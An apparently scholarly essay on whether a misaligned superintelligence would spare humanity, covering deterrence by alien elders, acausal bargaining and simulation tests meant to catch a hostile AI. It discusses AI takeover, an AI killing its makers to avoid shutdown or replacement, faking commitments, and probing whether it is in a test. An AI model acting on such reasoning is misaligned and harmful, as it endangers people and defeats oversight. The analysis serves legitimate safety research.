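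Elders would not need sympathy to enforce a rule against threatening others, either. Korhonen argues that peaceful civilisations would have an interest in uniting against an aggressor, and cites simulations in which peaceful but vigilant groups do better than aggressive ones in the long run. Bostrom similarly thinks a host might not welcome an antagonistic or quarrelsome superintelligence. But he also suggests that cosmic norms could allow each member a purview, a range of matters in which it may follow its own preferences. If a newcomer's treatment of its own makers falls within its purview, elders might not consider it their concern if the newcomer kills them.

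Korhonen also imagines advanced civilisations that use weaker ones as bait, watching them secretly or building decoys to draw out anyone hostile. A newcomer that believed this would be careful about attacking a primitive species around another star. It would have less reason to fear punishment for what it did at home, because the trap is meant for attackers from elsewhere. The watchers might treat the newcomer as the next stage of the civilisation they were observing.

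Only the third rule protects humans because of their relationship to the newcomer. The simplest reason for an elder to want this rule would be affection for its own makers. If those makers are alive and influential, they might insist on it. An elder could also enforce the rule for selfish reasons, if killing one's makers were a reliable sign that a newcomer is dangerous.

### Would killing one's makers be a warning sign?

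A newcomer that kills its makers may be a ruthless maximiser, or too short-sighted to keep its options open. Either way, it might betray other superintelligences as soon as it safely could. Korhonen's witnesses might suspect the same of a neighbour that had wiped out a species, even if it had never left its own solar system.

How much an elder can learn from a newcomer killing its makers depends on how often harmless newcomers do the same. Suppose that half of all newcomers are dangerous to their neighbours, and that 90 per cent of these kill their makers. If 30 per cent of harmless newcomers also do so, a killing should raise the elder's estimate of the probability that the newcomer is dangerous from 50 to 75 per cent. If 80 per cent of harmless newcomers do so, the estimate should rise only to 53 per cent.

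The higher figure could be realistic, because the newcomer's makers may be able to switch it off, change its goals or build a rival. A newcomer that would never attack a distant neighbour might kill its makers out of fear. Its behaviour towards much weaker creatures may also reveal little about how it would treat an equal. An elder has most reason to care how the newcomer treats weaker creatures if it expects to become the weaker party one day, but premise 3 doesn't describe elders that way.

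If newcomers knew that elders used this test, even dangerous ones would have a reason to pass it. Elders would then learn little from a pass. The test could still protect humans, though, because only a very reckless newcomer would fail it, and elders would have even more reason to distrust one that did.

The opposite custom could sustain itself in the same way. If nearly every superintelligence killed its makers, elders would not find it unusual when a newcomer did the same. They might be more suspicious of a newcomer that had spared its makers, who might still control it or be about to build something else. A newcomer can't tell from first principles which custom its elders follow, and it has never observed one.

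### Why elders might not mind

Elders might also sympathise with the newcomer. Audiences of human stories about creators and their creations don't always side with the creators. They often care more about how each side treated the other, and they tend to approve when victims overthrow cruel masters. An elder that looked into Earth's history might decide that humans had made a mind to serve them, altered it when it disobeyed and planned to replace it. Humans also don't think that everyone must serve the purposes of whatever produced them. For example, we don't feel that we betray evolution by using contraception, even though evolution produced us.

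Elders that did take humanity's side might not care enough to act. Most people disapprove of many things that happen in other countries, but would not support a war to stop them. A war between superintelligences could be far more destructive, and the victims would already be dead. Excluding the newcomer would be easier, but Korhonen argues that civilisations at very different levels can gain from trade, so an elder that shunned a useful partner would give up those gains. If elders did threaten war, the newcomer might refuse on principle to give in to threats, as the next section discusses.

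The most serious objection is that elders may be misaligned. If aligning a superintelligence is difficult, many civilisations will have failed to do it, and many elders will have killed or displaced their makers. Such elders could still punish a newcomer for doing the same, as a conqueror may outlaw conquest once it has everything it wants, but they would need some motive other than loyalty to makers.

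Sparing humans as a hedge against meeting an aligned elder still makes sense as long as the elders that would punish killing humans outweigh any hostile ones that would penalise sparing them. Indifferent elders don't affect the comparison.

Bostrom thinks that a host may care less about a new AI's particular goals than about how cooperative it is and how easily limited resources would satisfy it. Human goals seem fairly easy to satisfy in this sense, since most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. If failed attempts at alignment usually produce AIs with competing goals that no amount of resources would satisfy, the host might want humans to succeed at alignment.

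This preference would help humans less than it seems to. It gives elders a reason to hope that we solve the alignment problem, but a newcomer that is already misaligned could satisfy them by limiting how much it takes and keeping its promises. It wouldn't have to spare anyone on its home planet, unless elders saw sparing them as evidence of how cooperative it was.

Humans would be worse off in Bostrom's other case, where misaligned AIs generally end up with the same goal and most members of the host already have it. A misaligned newcomer from Earth would be their ally, so they would have no reason to punish it for killing humans. They might object if it set aside matter and energy for humans instead of using them for the shared goal.

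## Could a newcomer be restrained by elders it never meets?

Deterrence, as described so far, requires an elder to reach the newcomer, learn what it did and hurt it. Some writers think that even a mind in an unreachable galaxy could influence a newcomer, because the newcomer's own choice is evidence of what that mind will choose. Acausal reasoning means taking into account what other agents would choose when no signal can pass between you and them. If it works, it avoids the problems of distance and delay, but it requires strong assumptions about how the newcomer reasons and what it wants.

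### Playing against near-copies

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all would do better if everyone cooperated. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) uses a 20-player version adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. A player who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and a player who defects gets $5. Each player therefore ends up with $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects, but a lone defector gets $43.

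Now suppose the other 19 players are near-copies of you. One has forgotten a childhood memory, and another is better at basketball. You can't affect what they do, but the reasoning that leads you to cooperate will almost certainly lead them to cooperate too. In effect, you are choosing between $38 and $5. Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

Decision theories disagree about whether it is sound:

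- **Causal decision theory** recommends the act that would cause the best results. You should defect, because your choice has no effect on the copies.
- **Evidential decision theory** recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. You should cooperate, because your cooperating is strong evidence that the copies will.
- **Functional decision theory** recommends choosing as though you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere that anyone uses it. You should cooperate, because the copies use the same one.

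Philosophers haven't settled which decision theory is right, so we can't be sure which one a superintelligence would use. In a related puzzle called Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or the box and a sum of money beside it. A very reliable predictor has put a larger sum in the box only if it predicted that you would take the box alone. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30 per cent of professional philosophers would take both, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20 per cent would take only the closed box.

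The other players don't need to be perfect copies. In the 20-player game, you give up $5 by cooperating and gain $2 for each additional player who cooperates. Cooperating is better if it raises each other player's chance of cooperating by more than about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 other players, the threshold falls to a quarter of a percentage point.

### The bargain between two stars

The elder in Alexander's story has reason to be as frightened as 9-tsiak. Only one superintelligence can be the oldest, so even that one must have thought, when it first came into existence, that older ones probably existed.

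The elder describes two stars a thousand light years apart, each with a civilisation at about the same stage of development. Each civilisation sees the other as it was a thousand years ago. A superintelligence emerges at one of the stars. It may be the first, or the other civilisation may have produced one in the last thousand years, which wouldn't have arrived yet.

Neither mind knows which of them is stronger, so both have a reason to promise that the stronger will protect the weaker one's values, as long as this isn't too inconvenient. The story suggests that the stronger mind could leave the weaker one alone in its own star system, or that the two could perform a "values handshake", in which both adopt the average of their goals. If one wanted gardens and the other wanted telescopes, both would then build some of each.

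Humans aren't parties to this bargain. A new superintelligence might be the weaker of two superintelligences, but it knows it isn't a biological species, so it gains nothing from a rule that the strong must protect such species. The elder does say that a weaker mind could pursue its creators' values in its own territory, but a misaligned newcomer wouldn't want to.

### Which goals would accept?

We can test the bargain by giving control of everything a value of 1 and control of nothing a value of 0. The bargain guarantees each mind control of half, instead of an even chance of controlling everything or nothing.

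For a mind whose utility is linear, meaning each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, the gamble and the bargain are both worth 0.5. For a mind whose utility grows with the square root of its resources, the gamble is still worth 0.5 but the bargain is worth √0.5, or about 0.71.

A linear mind would therefore refuse half the universe as soon as its odds of winning were slightly better than even. In a comment on *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, the reader aphyer gave the example of a machine that simply wants as many paper clips as possible. It would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of a universe full of paper clips to the certainty of half a universe. A square-root mind would accept half unless its chance of winning was above 71 per cent. A mind that wanted one enormous structure, useless until it filled most of the universe, would refuse half even if its chance of winning was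 only 50 per cent.

Diminishing returns give the mind less reason to bargain if it cares about the total amount of something in the universe. Suppose its utility grows with the square root of all the art in the universe, and distant civilisations have already made 100 times as much as the disputed territory could hold. It would then value the second half of that territory almost as much as the first, and would refuse a bargain that gave it half if its chance of winning the whole territory were above about 50.1 per cent.

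Other facts could make even a linear mind accept a compromise. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything, an even chance of winning would be worth only 0.4 of the original total, so a linear mind would settle for half unless its chance of winning were above 62.5 per cent. The two minds' goals might also be compatible. If they could build something that satisfied each of them 70 per cent as well as total control would, both would prefer that to an even chance of total control.

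The odds needn't be even, either. Another reader, Eponymous, pointed out that a superintelligence created early in the universe's history would have good reason to think it was older than any other it might meet. Suppose one mind has an 80 per cent chance of being the stronger. If both have square-root utility, it would want at least 64 per cent of the resources and the other would accept as little as 4 per cent, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. If both have linear utility, they would want at least 80 and 20 per cent respectively, so neither could gain without the other losing. The oldest minds therefore have the least reason to promise restraint, even though their restraint would matter most to everyone else.

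### Why not kill every younger mind?

A reader called suntzuanime proposed the opposite policy, which is to commit to murdering every younger mind and every civilisation that might produce one. Suntzuanime argued that if nobody has murdered you yet, you must be the oldest. Chevron replied that a stronger mind may not have reached you yet.

Killing can still look attractive. Suppose that two square-root minds have an even chance of being the stronger, and that sparing the weaker means sharing everything equally. This table shows what each policy is worth to a mind before it knows which of them is stronger:

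| Its own policy | If the other's policy is to spare | If the other's policy is to kill |
|---|---|---|
| Spare | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Kill | 0.85 | 0.50 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each mind does better by killing, whatever the other's policy, but both would prefer mutual sparing to mutual killing. A mind that used evidential decision theory would spare only if its choice to do so were evidence that the other mind was at least 41 percentage points more likely to spare. For linear minds, even perfect correlation between their choices would only make the two policies equally good.

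A correlation of 41 points is a lot to expect between minds from different planets. Oesterheld is right that agents with very different values can still make decisions in similar ways, but we can't infer from this how closely two superintelligences of unrelated design would match. The more alike they are, the more likely they are to share goals, in which case they have less need for a bargain.

The correlation also matters less once a mind knows what the others have chosen. Oesterheld imagines that you are about to post your decision to cooperate in the 20-player game when a postal worker, who is almost never wrong, tells you that 18 of the others will defect. Your choice is no longer useful evidence about theirs, so you have lost your reason to cooperate. Similarly, when the two superintelligences meet, the stronger one knows that it is stronger, yet it has to keep a promise that it made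 only because it didn't know this.

Alexander's characters deal with the problem by promising to spare only minds that have made the same promise. A killer then won't be spared when it is the weaker party, so its policy is worth only 0.5, compared with 0.71 for two minds that both make the promise. This removes the incentive to kill, but only if each mind can find out what the other has really promised. Naclador, another reader, doubted that neural networks, which people train rather than program, could ever prove this to one another. A mind that could fake the promise convincingly would again get the killer's 0.85.

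### Promises to minds that don't exist

When the elder demands that 9-tsiak also spare civilisations that have not yet built a superintelligence, 9-tsiak objects that nonexistent beings have no leverage. If the elder exists, its makers have already built it, so it would have no reason to carry out its threat against minds that refuse.

The elder replies by citing Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in a desert, and a driver offers to take you to town if you will pay on arrival. The driver can tell whether you mean it. Once you are in town, you gain nothing by paying, but the driver only takes people who would pay. The elder intends to behave like a hitchhiker who pays, as though its choice could affect whether it ever came into existence.

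Loquat, another commenter on *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, thought this was absurd, because a mind considering the bargain already exists and nothing it does can erase its past. Loquat suggested that such a mind would do better to make peace with existing superintelligences but conquer any civilisation that might create a new competitor, and called this the "market collusion" theory of AI.

A defender of the elder could appeal to updatelessness, which means following the policy that would have looked best before you learned which situation you were in. Oesterheld explains it with a game in which a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it expects you would have paid on tails. Paying after you see tails just loses you $100, but before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950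 on average. An updateless mind would pay, and might similarly spare young civilisations even though its own civilisation was no longer in danger.

But it is unclear from whose point of view this policy is supposed to look best. The player in the coin game existed before the toss and wanted money all along, whereas perhaps nobody wanted to maximise A before 9-tsiak existed.

Seth, another reader, saw a problem with the elder's demand that nobody disturb young civilisations. In the story, the elder makes this demand because a species that saw nearby stars vanish might found a religion and come to value different things. But that species might then build a superintelligence with those religious values, which would owe its existence to the disturbance. By the elder's reasoning, that superintelligence could demand that others interfere. The story doesn't explain why 9-tsiak should listen to only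 one of these possible minds.

### Refusing to give in to threats

The commenter sidereal answered the elder more bluntly: "I don't negotiate with counterfactual terrorists." Some people who think about acausal reasoning agree that a rational agent should ignore threats. They define a threat as a commitment to do something harmful that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to do. If newcomers never gave in to threats, elders would gain nothing by making them.

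Suppose an elder considers threatening a newcomer. It would gain 10 units if the newcomer obeyed, and lose 2 by carrying out the threat if the newcomer refused. Making the threat is worthwhile only if the chance of obedience is more than one in six. If the elder can predict that the newcomer will refuse, it has no reason to make the threat.

This policy is dangerous if the elder committed to its threat before predicting what newcomers would do, or predicted wrongly. The elder may then carry out the threat, and both sides lose. A newcomer that had never met an elder would find it hard to know whether its refusal had already prevented the threat or would bring on the punishment.

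The policy also applies only to threats in this narrow sense. If a newcomer killed its makers, an elder might destroy it for fear of being next, or avoid trading with it because it seemed untrustworthy. The elder would be protecting itself, so even a newcomer that ignored threats would have to take these reactions into account. Elders with their own reasons to punish are therefore more likely to deter such a newcomer than elders that punish only to set an example.

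### Cooperation without threats

Oesterheld describes a form of acausal reasoning, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), that doesn't need threats. It assumes the universe is so large that it probably contains many minds that reason alike but want different things. These minds can't reach one another, but each can use some of its local resources to promote the others' goals.

In Oesterheld's example, a mind that cares only about reducing suffering has removed nearly all of it from its own region. It could spend its remaining resources on reducing suffering by one more unit, or on creating a happy society full of art and science, worth 100 units to minds elsewhere. An art lover far away has made plenty of art and could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If the same reasoning leads each to help the other, both are better off.

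This differs from trade because the mind that receives help doesn't have to be the one that returns it. A mind that helps a stranger gains evidence that other minds like it are helping strangers too, and some of those strangers may share its goals. It doesn't need to simulate anyone or check that they have kept their word. No one punishes a mind that refuses, but it has less reason to expect that others are helping it.

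ECL therefore doesn't require the other minds to be able to reach, overpower or observe the newcomer. They could even be younger than the newcomer, or in another universe. But the newcomer has to care about what happens in places it will never see. If it only wants paper clips in its own galaxy, it has nothing to gain from paper clips elsewhere.

The correlations could be very weak and still matter. Oesterheld considers a case in which 99.99 per cent of minds are uncorrelated with ours, but a billion are correlated. If our cooperation makes each of the billion one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more of them to do so.

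Large numbers aren't enough on their own, though. If a newcomer gives resources to other goals, this is also evidence that distant minds with its own goal are giving theirs away. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that the newcomer has to weigh these losses against the gains. In one of his examples, there are two kinds of mind with different goals, and each goal has square-root returns. Let *p* be the chance that a distant mind has the other goal, and suppose that every mind gives a share *x* of its resources to the goal it doesn't hold. Each can then expect

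(1 − *p*)√(1 − *x*) + *p*√*x*

from a typical distant region. This is how the best choice of *x* changes with *p*:

| Chance that a distant mind has the other goal | Best share to give away | Gain over giving nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

As *p* shrinks, the gain falls roughly with its square, because a mind that expects less help from others also gives less. With logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, the gain falls more slowly. Treutlein notes that *p* can also reflect how similarly the minds reason. If nearly all the minds most like the newcomer share its goal, it should treat *p* as small and expect to gain very little.

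Even 1.2 per cent of a newcomer's resources could support humans lavishly, but the newcomer would use that share for whatever the other cooperating minds wanted. Humans would benefit only if some of those minds wanted the species that made newcomers to survive. A small minority might be enough, because keeping one species alive takes so few resources and extinction can't be reversed.

But Treutlein shows that some otherwise reasonable compromises are unstable, because a group of cooperators can do better by dealing only with one another. Minds that don't care about makers might therefore leave out the minority that do. He adds that threats could matter even if nobody makes one explicitly, because minds working out a fair compromise might consider how much harm each could have threatened. In some cases, a compromise that starts from such threats leaves a participant worse off than if nobody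 had cooperated.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, lists later work on ECL in its *Overview* but says ECL isn't currently one of its research priorities.

### Rewards in places the newcomer can't reach

Bostrom describes a kind of indirect influence that is closer to trade. A cosmic host may control places that the newcomer cares about but can't reach, and it could treat those places according to how it predicts the newcomer will behave. For instance, a distant host might fill a galaxy with whatever 9-tsiak means by A if it predicted that minds like 9-tsiak would spare their makers, and leave the galaxy empty if it predicted they wouldn't.

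Bostrom suggests that a member of the host might want the newcomer to behave well, even if it doesn't care about the newcomer's makers, because another member's conduct depends on how it predicts the newcomer will behave. He also expects a superintelligence to be easier to influence in this way than humans are.

For this to protect humans, the host would have to predict the behaviour of minds it had never seen, perhaps by modelling many possible newcomers. The newcomer would then have to work out which behaviour the host rewarded. If it thought some hosts rewarded sparing one's makers and others rewarded killing them, only the difference between the two incentives would influence it.

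More knowledge might also weaken the newcomer's motive to follow cosmic norms. Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons for doing so depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation may no longer have. The postal worker similarly weakened the motive of the player who was about to cooperate.

### Does the choice of decision theory matter?

The forum post about why a superintelligence might preserve its progenitors ranks decision theories by how much reason they would give a newcomer to spare humans. Functional decision theory and its updateless relatives come first, because the newcomer's treatment of humans may be linked to how similar minds treat their own makers. Evidential decision theory comes second. According to the post, it could favour either choice, since a newcomer might take killing humans as a sign that it was the kind of ruthless maximiser that tends to survive.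 Causal decision theory comes last, because it gives the newcomer a reason only if sparing humans would cause something the newcomer wants.

Ranking the causal reasoner last is right if the newcomer will never meet anyone. But if elders can watch and punish it, a causal reasoner might be the easiest to deter. It would compare the likely punishment with what it could gain by killing humans, whereas a functional reasoner might refuse on principle to give in to a threat. Oesterheld also points out that a causal reasoner would want to bind itself before anyone copied or modelled it. A newcomer could do this in its first moments to influence elders that would later see its light, but this wouldn't influence minds that never would.

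It is also doubtful that functional decision theory should rank above evidential decision theory. Functional decision theory has no agreed formal definition, so it is unclear how similar two minds must be to count as using the same procedure. An evidential reasoner can respond to any correlation, however loose. The post may also exaggerate the risk of ruthlessness. In Oesterheld's example, wet grass is no evidence of rain if you already know that the sprinkler has been on. Similarly, a newcomer that already knew its own goals and abilities would learn little more about its chances of survival by killing humans.

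The ranking also leaves out what the newcomer wants. By sparing its makers, it gains evidence that similar minds are sparing theirs. But if it wants only paper clips, it doesn't care whether those minds' makers survive. It has a reason to spare humans only if minds that spare their makers are also more likely to make paper clips for strangers or to leave other superintelligences alone. None of the three decision theories implies that they are.

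## What if the overseers are running a simulation?

If the newcomer lives in a simulated world, the simulator is an older superintelligence that can punish it without crossing space or winning a war. The newcomer doesn't need acausal reasoning to take this threat seriously, because a mind that cares only about the effects of its own acts could still fear that the simulator will stop the program.

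### The simulation argument

Bostrom's simulation argument, from 2003, is that at least one of these claims is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage survive long enough to be able to run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors.
2. Almost none of those that survive choose to run many.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Let *F* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to run such simulations, and *N* the average number of simulated histories that each of them runs. If simulated and real histories contain about as many people as each other, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

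*FN* / (*FN* + 1).

If one civilisation in a thousand runs a million simulated histories, there are 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, and 99.9 per cent of people live in simulations. A million may be a low figure, since *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* conservatively estimates that a single advanced computer could simulate all of human history a million times every second.

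The assumption in the simulation argument that humans dispute most is that a computer could have experiences like ours. A new superintelligence that already runs on a computer doesn't need that assumption, so it may find the argument more persuasive than we do.

### Easier premises and new ones

Simulators meet three of the premises that cause trouble for distant elders:

| Premise | An elder in a distant galaxy | A simulator |
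|---|---|---|
| Reach | May need hundreds of millions of years to arrive | Already controls everything in the simulated world |
| Strength | May have no better technology than a mature newcomer | Can pause, change or delete the newcomer |
| Observation | Sees faint, old light, and later perhaps forged records | Can read every record, including the newcomer's memory |

This version of the argument works only if the new superintelligence gives real weight to the possibility that it lives in a simulation. Most people who hear the simulation argument carry on as before, and a superintelligence might too. The simulators must also judge how it treats humans and reward restraint.

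Bostrom's argument doesn't help with those last two requirements. His simulators might be historians who want an accurate record, in which case they would let the newcomer do whatever it would have done anyway. They might want entertainment. A misaligned superintelligence might run simulations to find out what sort of rivals it is likely to meet, or to pick out a ruthless ally. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) tells hostile AIs that they are probably in a simulation that tests their benevolence. But simulators need a reason to run that particular test, and there are two proposals for what that reason might be.

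### Nelson's proposal

In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, that humans could promise to run the test themselves. He imagined a hostile AI that wants to complete a long calculation and plans to turn the Earth into computers to do it. His proposal works like this:

1. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, people publicly promise that if they succeed in building a friendly one, they will ask it to create a copy of the hostile AI they might have built instead.
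2. The copy receives the beliefs, goals and observations that the original would have had, so neither can tell which of them it is.
3. If the copy tries to destroy humanity, they stop it, and it never finishes its calculation.
4. If the copy reforms, they let it finish the calculation by harmless means.

A hostile AI in the real world would know about the promise and might spare humans in case it was the copy.

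The philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case in 2004. Dr. Evil, who is about to attack the Earth, learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, because he can't be sure he isn't the duplicate. In the blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson notes that Elga was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion, and guesses that Elga himself would have refused to surrender.

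Elsewhere on the blog, Nelson gives a numerical example. An AI that seizes the world and ignores its makers' interests gets a reward of 1. If it leaves them reasonable freedom, it gets 0.999. A simulator would give 0.999 to the considerate AI and nothing to the ruthless one, so the AI does better by being considerate if the chance that it is in the simulation is above 0.1 per cent.

He also lists ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered whether it was in a simulation. Its makers might have built in the assumption that its world is real, or it might have evolved that assumption because it was useful. Its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation, or include a rule against letting anyone manipulate it. Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but was worth trying, given the stakes.

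Some readers thought a sensible AI would refuse to give in, as some agents refuse other threats. Whether Nelson's plan is a threat depends on what the AI wants. If it only wants somebody to finish the calculation, a stopped copy leaves it no worse off than if the copy had never existed, so the plan is closer to an offer. If it wants every copy of itself to survive, people have created a copy to endanger it, which looks much more like a threat.

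Nelson's AI is also unusually easy to reward, because a finite calculation takes few resources. An AI that wants as many paper clips as possible would need a much larger reward, and would probably want it in the real world.

### Matolcsi's offer

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes offering a misaligned AI planets in return for sparing humanity. If humans align a superintelligence and later settle a large part of the universe, they should use a small fraction of it to simulate many societies that are about to build a superintelligence. When a misaligned AI takes over a simulated world, the humans running the simulation watch how it treats the inhabitants.

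To pass, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave the humans alone. It must also bind itself and its successors to let the humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It can then pursue its own goals elsewhere. The simulators reveal themselves and, if the AI passes, give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, it may get no more than a computer to run on.

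Matolcsi's post also suggests that the simulators would reduce the AI's reward the more people it killed while taking over, but would still give it two planets if it let some humans survive permanently in freedom. They would give it as many as ten more planets for improvements to Earth that the inhabitants accepted.

If the AI wants only to survive, the simulators could ask for much more. They could guarantee survival to an AI that handed power to a successor aligned with humans, give a 50 per cent chance to one that merely left humans alone, and give at most a 25 per cent chance to one that harmed them unnecessarily. Suppose handing over power in the real world would reduce the AI's chance of survival from 100 to 99 per cent. It should still hand over power, rather than merely leave humans alone, if the chance that it is in a test exceeds about 2 per cent.

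Matolcsi doesn't consider any of this a threat. He wants every AI the simulators create, including those that fail, to be glad it exists, and he rejects punishing them. But the offer gives little protection to people in the way during the takeover. In the real world, a slightly better chance of controlling the universe is worth far more to the AI than ten planets, so it might still use weapons that kill billions.

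### How likely would a test have to be?

Let *s* be the chance that the newcomer is in a simulation that tests its conduct, *c* the share of resources it gives up by sparing humans in the real world, and *r* the reward for sparing them in the test. If the newcomer values each unit of resources equally and expects nothing for failing, sparing humans pays when *sr* is greater than (1 − *s*)*c*, or

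*s* > *c* / (*c* + *r*).

| What the newcomer gives up | What the simulators offer | Chance of a test at which sparing pays |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | 10 planets | 9.1% |
| One planet | 1 million planets | About 1 in a million |
| One hundred-millionth of reachable resources | 10 planets | Over 99.9999% |
| One hundred-millionth of reachable resources | One ten-millionth of reachable resources | 9.1% |

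The last two rows account for the delay that working around humans might cause. A newcomer could start settling the universe sooner if it used the whole Earth as its first factory. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one five-billionth of the reachable universe. He estimates that a year's delay might lose the newcomer as much as one hundred-millionth of it if rival aliens are also expanding. Ten planets would then be far too small an offer, so he suggests that humans might offer about one ten-millionth of their resources instead.

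It is unclear whether keeping humans alive would delay the newcomer. It might need the time anyway to work out how to control its own successors, or it could build its factories on Mars instead of on Earth. The commenter habryka thought the danger during the delay also mattered, because another hostile AI or some other disaster could stop the newcomer before it left Earth.

### Who would pay?

It is tempting to think that humans could make the offer irresistible by running enough simulations. But suppose a fraction *a* of civilisations like ours succeed at alignment, and each of them runs *N* tests with a reward of *r*. Misaligned newcomers then take over in the remaining 1 − *a*. For every (1 − *a*) real newcomers there are *aN* simulated ones, so sparing humans pays if

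*aNr* > (1 − *a*)*c*.

Here *Nr* is the total that each successful civilisation gives away if every AI passes. A million tests with a reward of ten planets each give the newcomer the same incentive as one test with a reward of ten million. Soares therefore argued that the number of simulations makes no difference for a given total. Matolcsi agreed that this holds for a newcomer that only maximises its expected resources, but suspected that a real one might ignore a tiny chance of an enormous reward and respond better to a large chance of a modest one.

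The total bill depends heavily on how many civilisations succeed:

| Fraction of civilisations that succeed | Planets each must pay for every planet the newcomers give up |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 1 |
| 1% | More than 99 |
| 0.1% | More than 999 |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | More than about 4 × 10²² |

The last row comes from an objection by Soares about the branches of reality in quantum physics. He thinks nearly all the branches that split from ours recently probably share the same outcome, whether humans win or lose. We might give ourselves a 50 per cent chance of solving alignment because we don't know how hard it is, but if it is very hard here, it is very hard in almost every nearby branch. If success required 75 quantum events to go our way, each with even odds, the survivors in the few successful branches would struggle to bargain for even one star for humans in the others.

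Matolcsi replied that those offering the deal don't have to be such close relatives. They could be from a branch of history that split from ours 200 years ago, or from any civilisation similar enough to ours to have thought of the same deal. Soares accepted that branches which split off earlier had much better odds of surviving, but pointed out that their survivors would have many more lost worlds to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

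Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, widened the group that might cover the loss to all evolved life. He guessed that such life might control half of all resources and thought that even a thousandth would probably be enough. By the formula above, if the successful civilisations controlled a thousandth of all resources, they could cover a loss of one hundred-millionth per newcomer by giving up about one hundred-thousandth of what they owned. They could spare that much, but they would have to be willing to give it up.

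People might not keep the promise. Soares thought they could get more value from using all their resources themselves. Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that anyone today could bind people after a successful transition to superintelligence, and compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all future wealth on comic books. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a childhood promise that took only a hundred-millionth of the money. If living people shared the universe equally, 80 of them could provide that fraction by giving up their whole shares.

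The offer can still work if the newcomer doubts that the simulators will keep their word. If it thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance they will, the ten-planet offer is worth five planets on average, and the break-even chance of a test rises from 9.1 to 16.7 per cent. But successful humans may have a better use for their resources. habryka suggested that anyone who wants more worlds in which humans survive could create them directly instead of trading for them.

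### Rival simulators

Lucius Bushnaq replied to Matolcsi that an AI that wiped out humanity could also run simulations of young AIs, and leave them free to do as they liked. If humans have a small chance *p* of winning and would run *S* tests, the AI needs only about *Sp*/*q* simulations of its own to keep its younger self's estimated chance of being in a human test down to a low value *q*. For example, if humans have a 1 per cent chance of winning and would run a million tests, about 90,000 rival simulations would keep the estimate at 10 per cent.

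For a newcomer that maximises its expected resources, this matters less than it seems to. If the newcomer would gain nothing in the rival simulations whether or not it spared humans, they don't favour either choice. They make a human test and the real world less likely by the same proportion, so the comparison between those two stays the same. They could still make a difference to a newcomer that ignored chances below some threshold.

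Simulators that reward ruthlessness are a more serious problem. Suppose the newcomer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it is in a simulation where it will get ten planets for killing everyone. Sparing humans would then be the better choice only if the chance of a human test were above 13.2 per cent, rather than 9.1 per cent. The next section considers how far such opposite possibilities cancel out.

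Matolcsi expects humans to outbid a ruthless AI. The AI would save only one planet by bargaining with its younger self, so if it values every planet equally, it won't give up more than one in return. Some humans would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth. This is a good answer to an AI that bids only to recover Earth, but not to simulators who value ruthlessness for other reasons. Matolcsi acknowledges that the newcomer might think of so many possible simulators that it stops trying to please any of them, though he considers this unlikely. He thinks successful descendants of humans have at least as much reason to simulate this moment as misaligned AIs do.

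The simulators most likely to reward kindness may be the most reluctant to run the test, because a convincing history of Earth would seem to include wars, famines and a hostile takeover, in which its inhabitants might suffer. Matolcsi would prefer to use inhabitants without feelings, or actors from outside the simulation. If neither was possible, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed. Successful humans might instead decide that such experiments are wrong, and a new superintelligence could anticipate that decision.

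### Could a superintelligence tell the difference?

Matolcsi's offer is for an AI that can take over the world but has not yet built much more intelligent successors. To earn the reward, the AI must commit to the offer's terms before it tries to find out whether its world is real. Simulators would count investigating first as a failure, so an AI that did this would get the same results as one that ignored the offer. In the real world, it would learn that it could take the Earth, and in a simulation, it would lose the reward.

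Later, as the new superintelligence spread through the galaxy, it would become more confident that nobody would simulate so large a world. By then its commitment would already protect humans. But it would have to make a promise that much more capable successors couldn't escape, which Matolcsi recognises is close to solving the alignment problem. He would give it as long as it needed to do this. He also thinks it could hardly rule out a simulation, because it wouldn't know how much computing power was available outside, or even whether the same physical laws applied there.

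The commenter dxu was less sure, because an ideal reasoner could distinguish a very good simulation from a perfect one, and if it knew which worlds simulators were likely to create, it might find that its own wasn't among them. dxu acknowledged that a mind with limited computing power couldn't do this exactly. Soares agreed that even a superintelligence would probably find it hard to fool another one about this. If they are right, the offer works only on a newcomer that decides early. One that was already far beyond human ability when it took over might never be uncertain enough about whether it was in a simulation to accept the offer.

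Soares had also argued that simulators would waste most of their effort on AIs that never existed in any branch of reality, but after a private discussion with Matolcsi he conceded that this was a mistake. Simulators could, for example, wait for a real civilisation in their territory to build a misaligned AI, and test that one.

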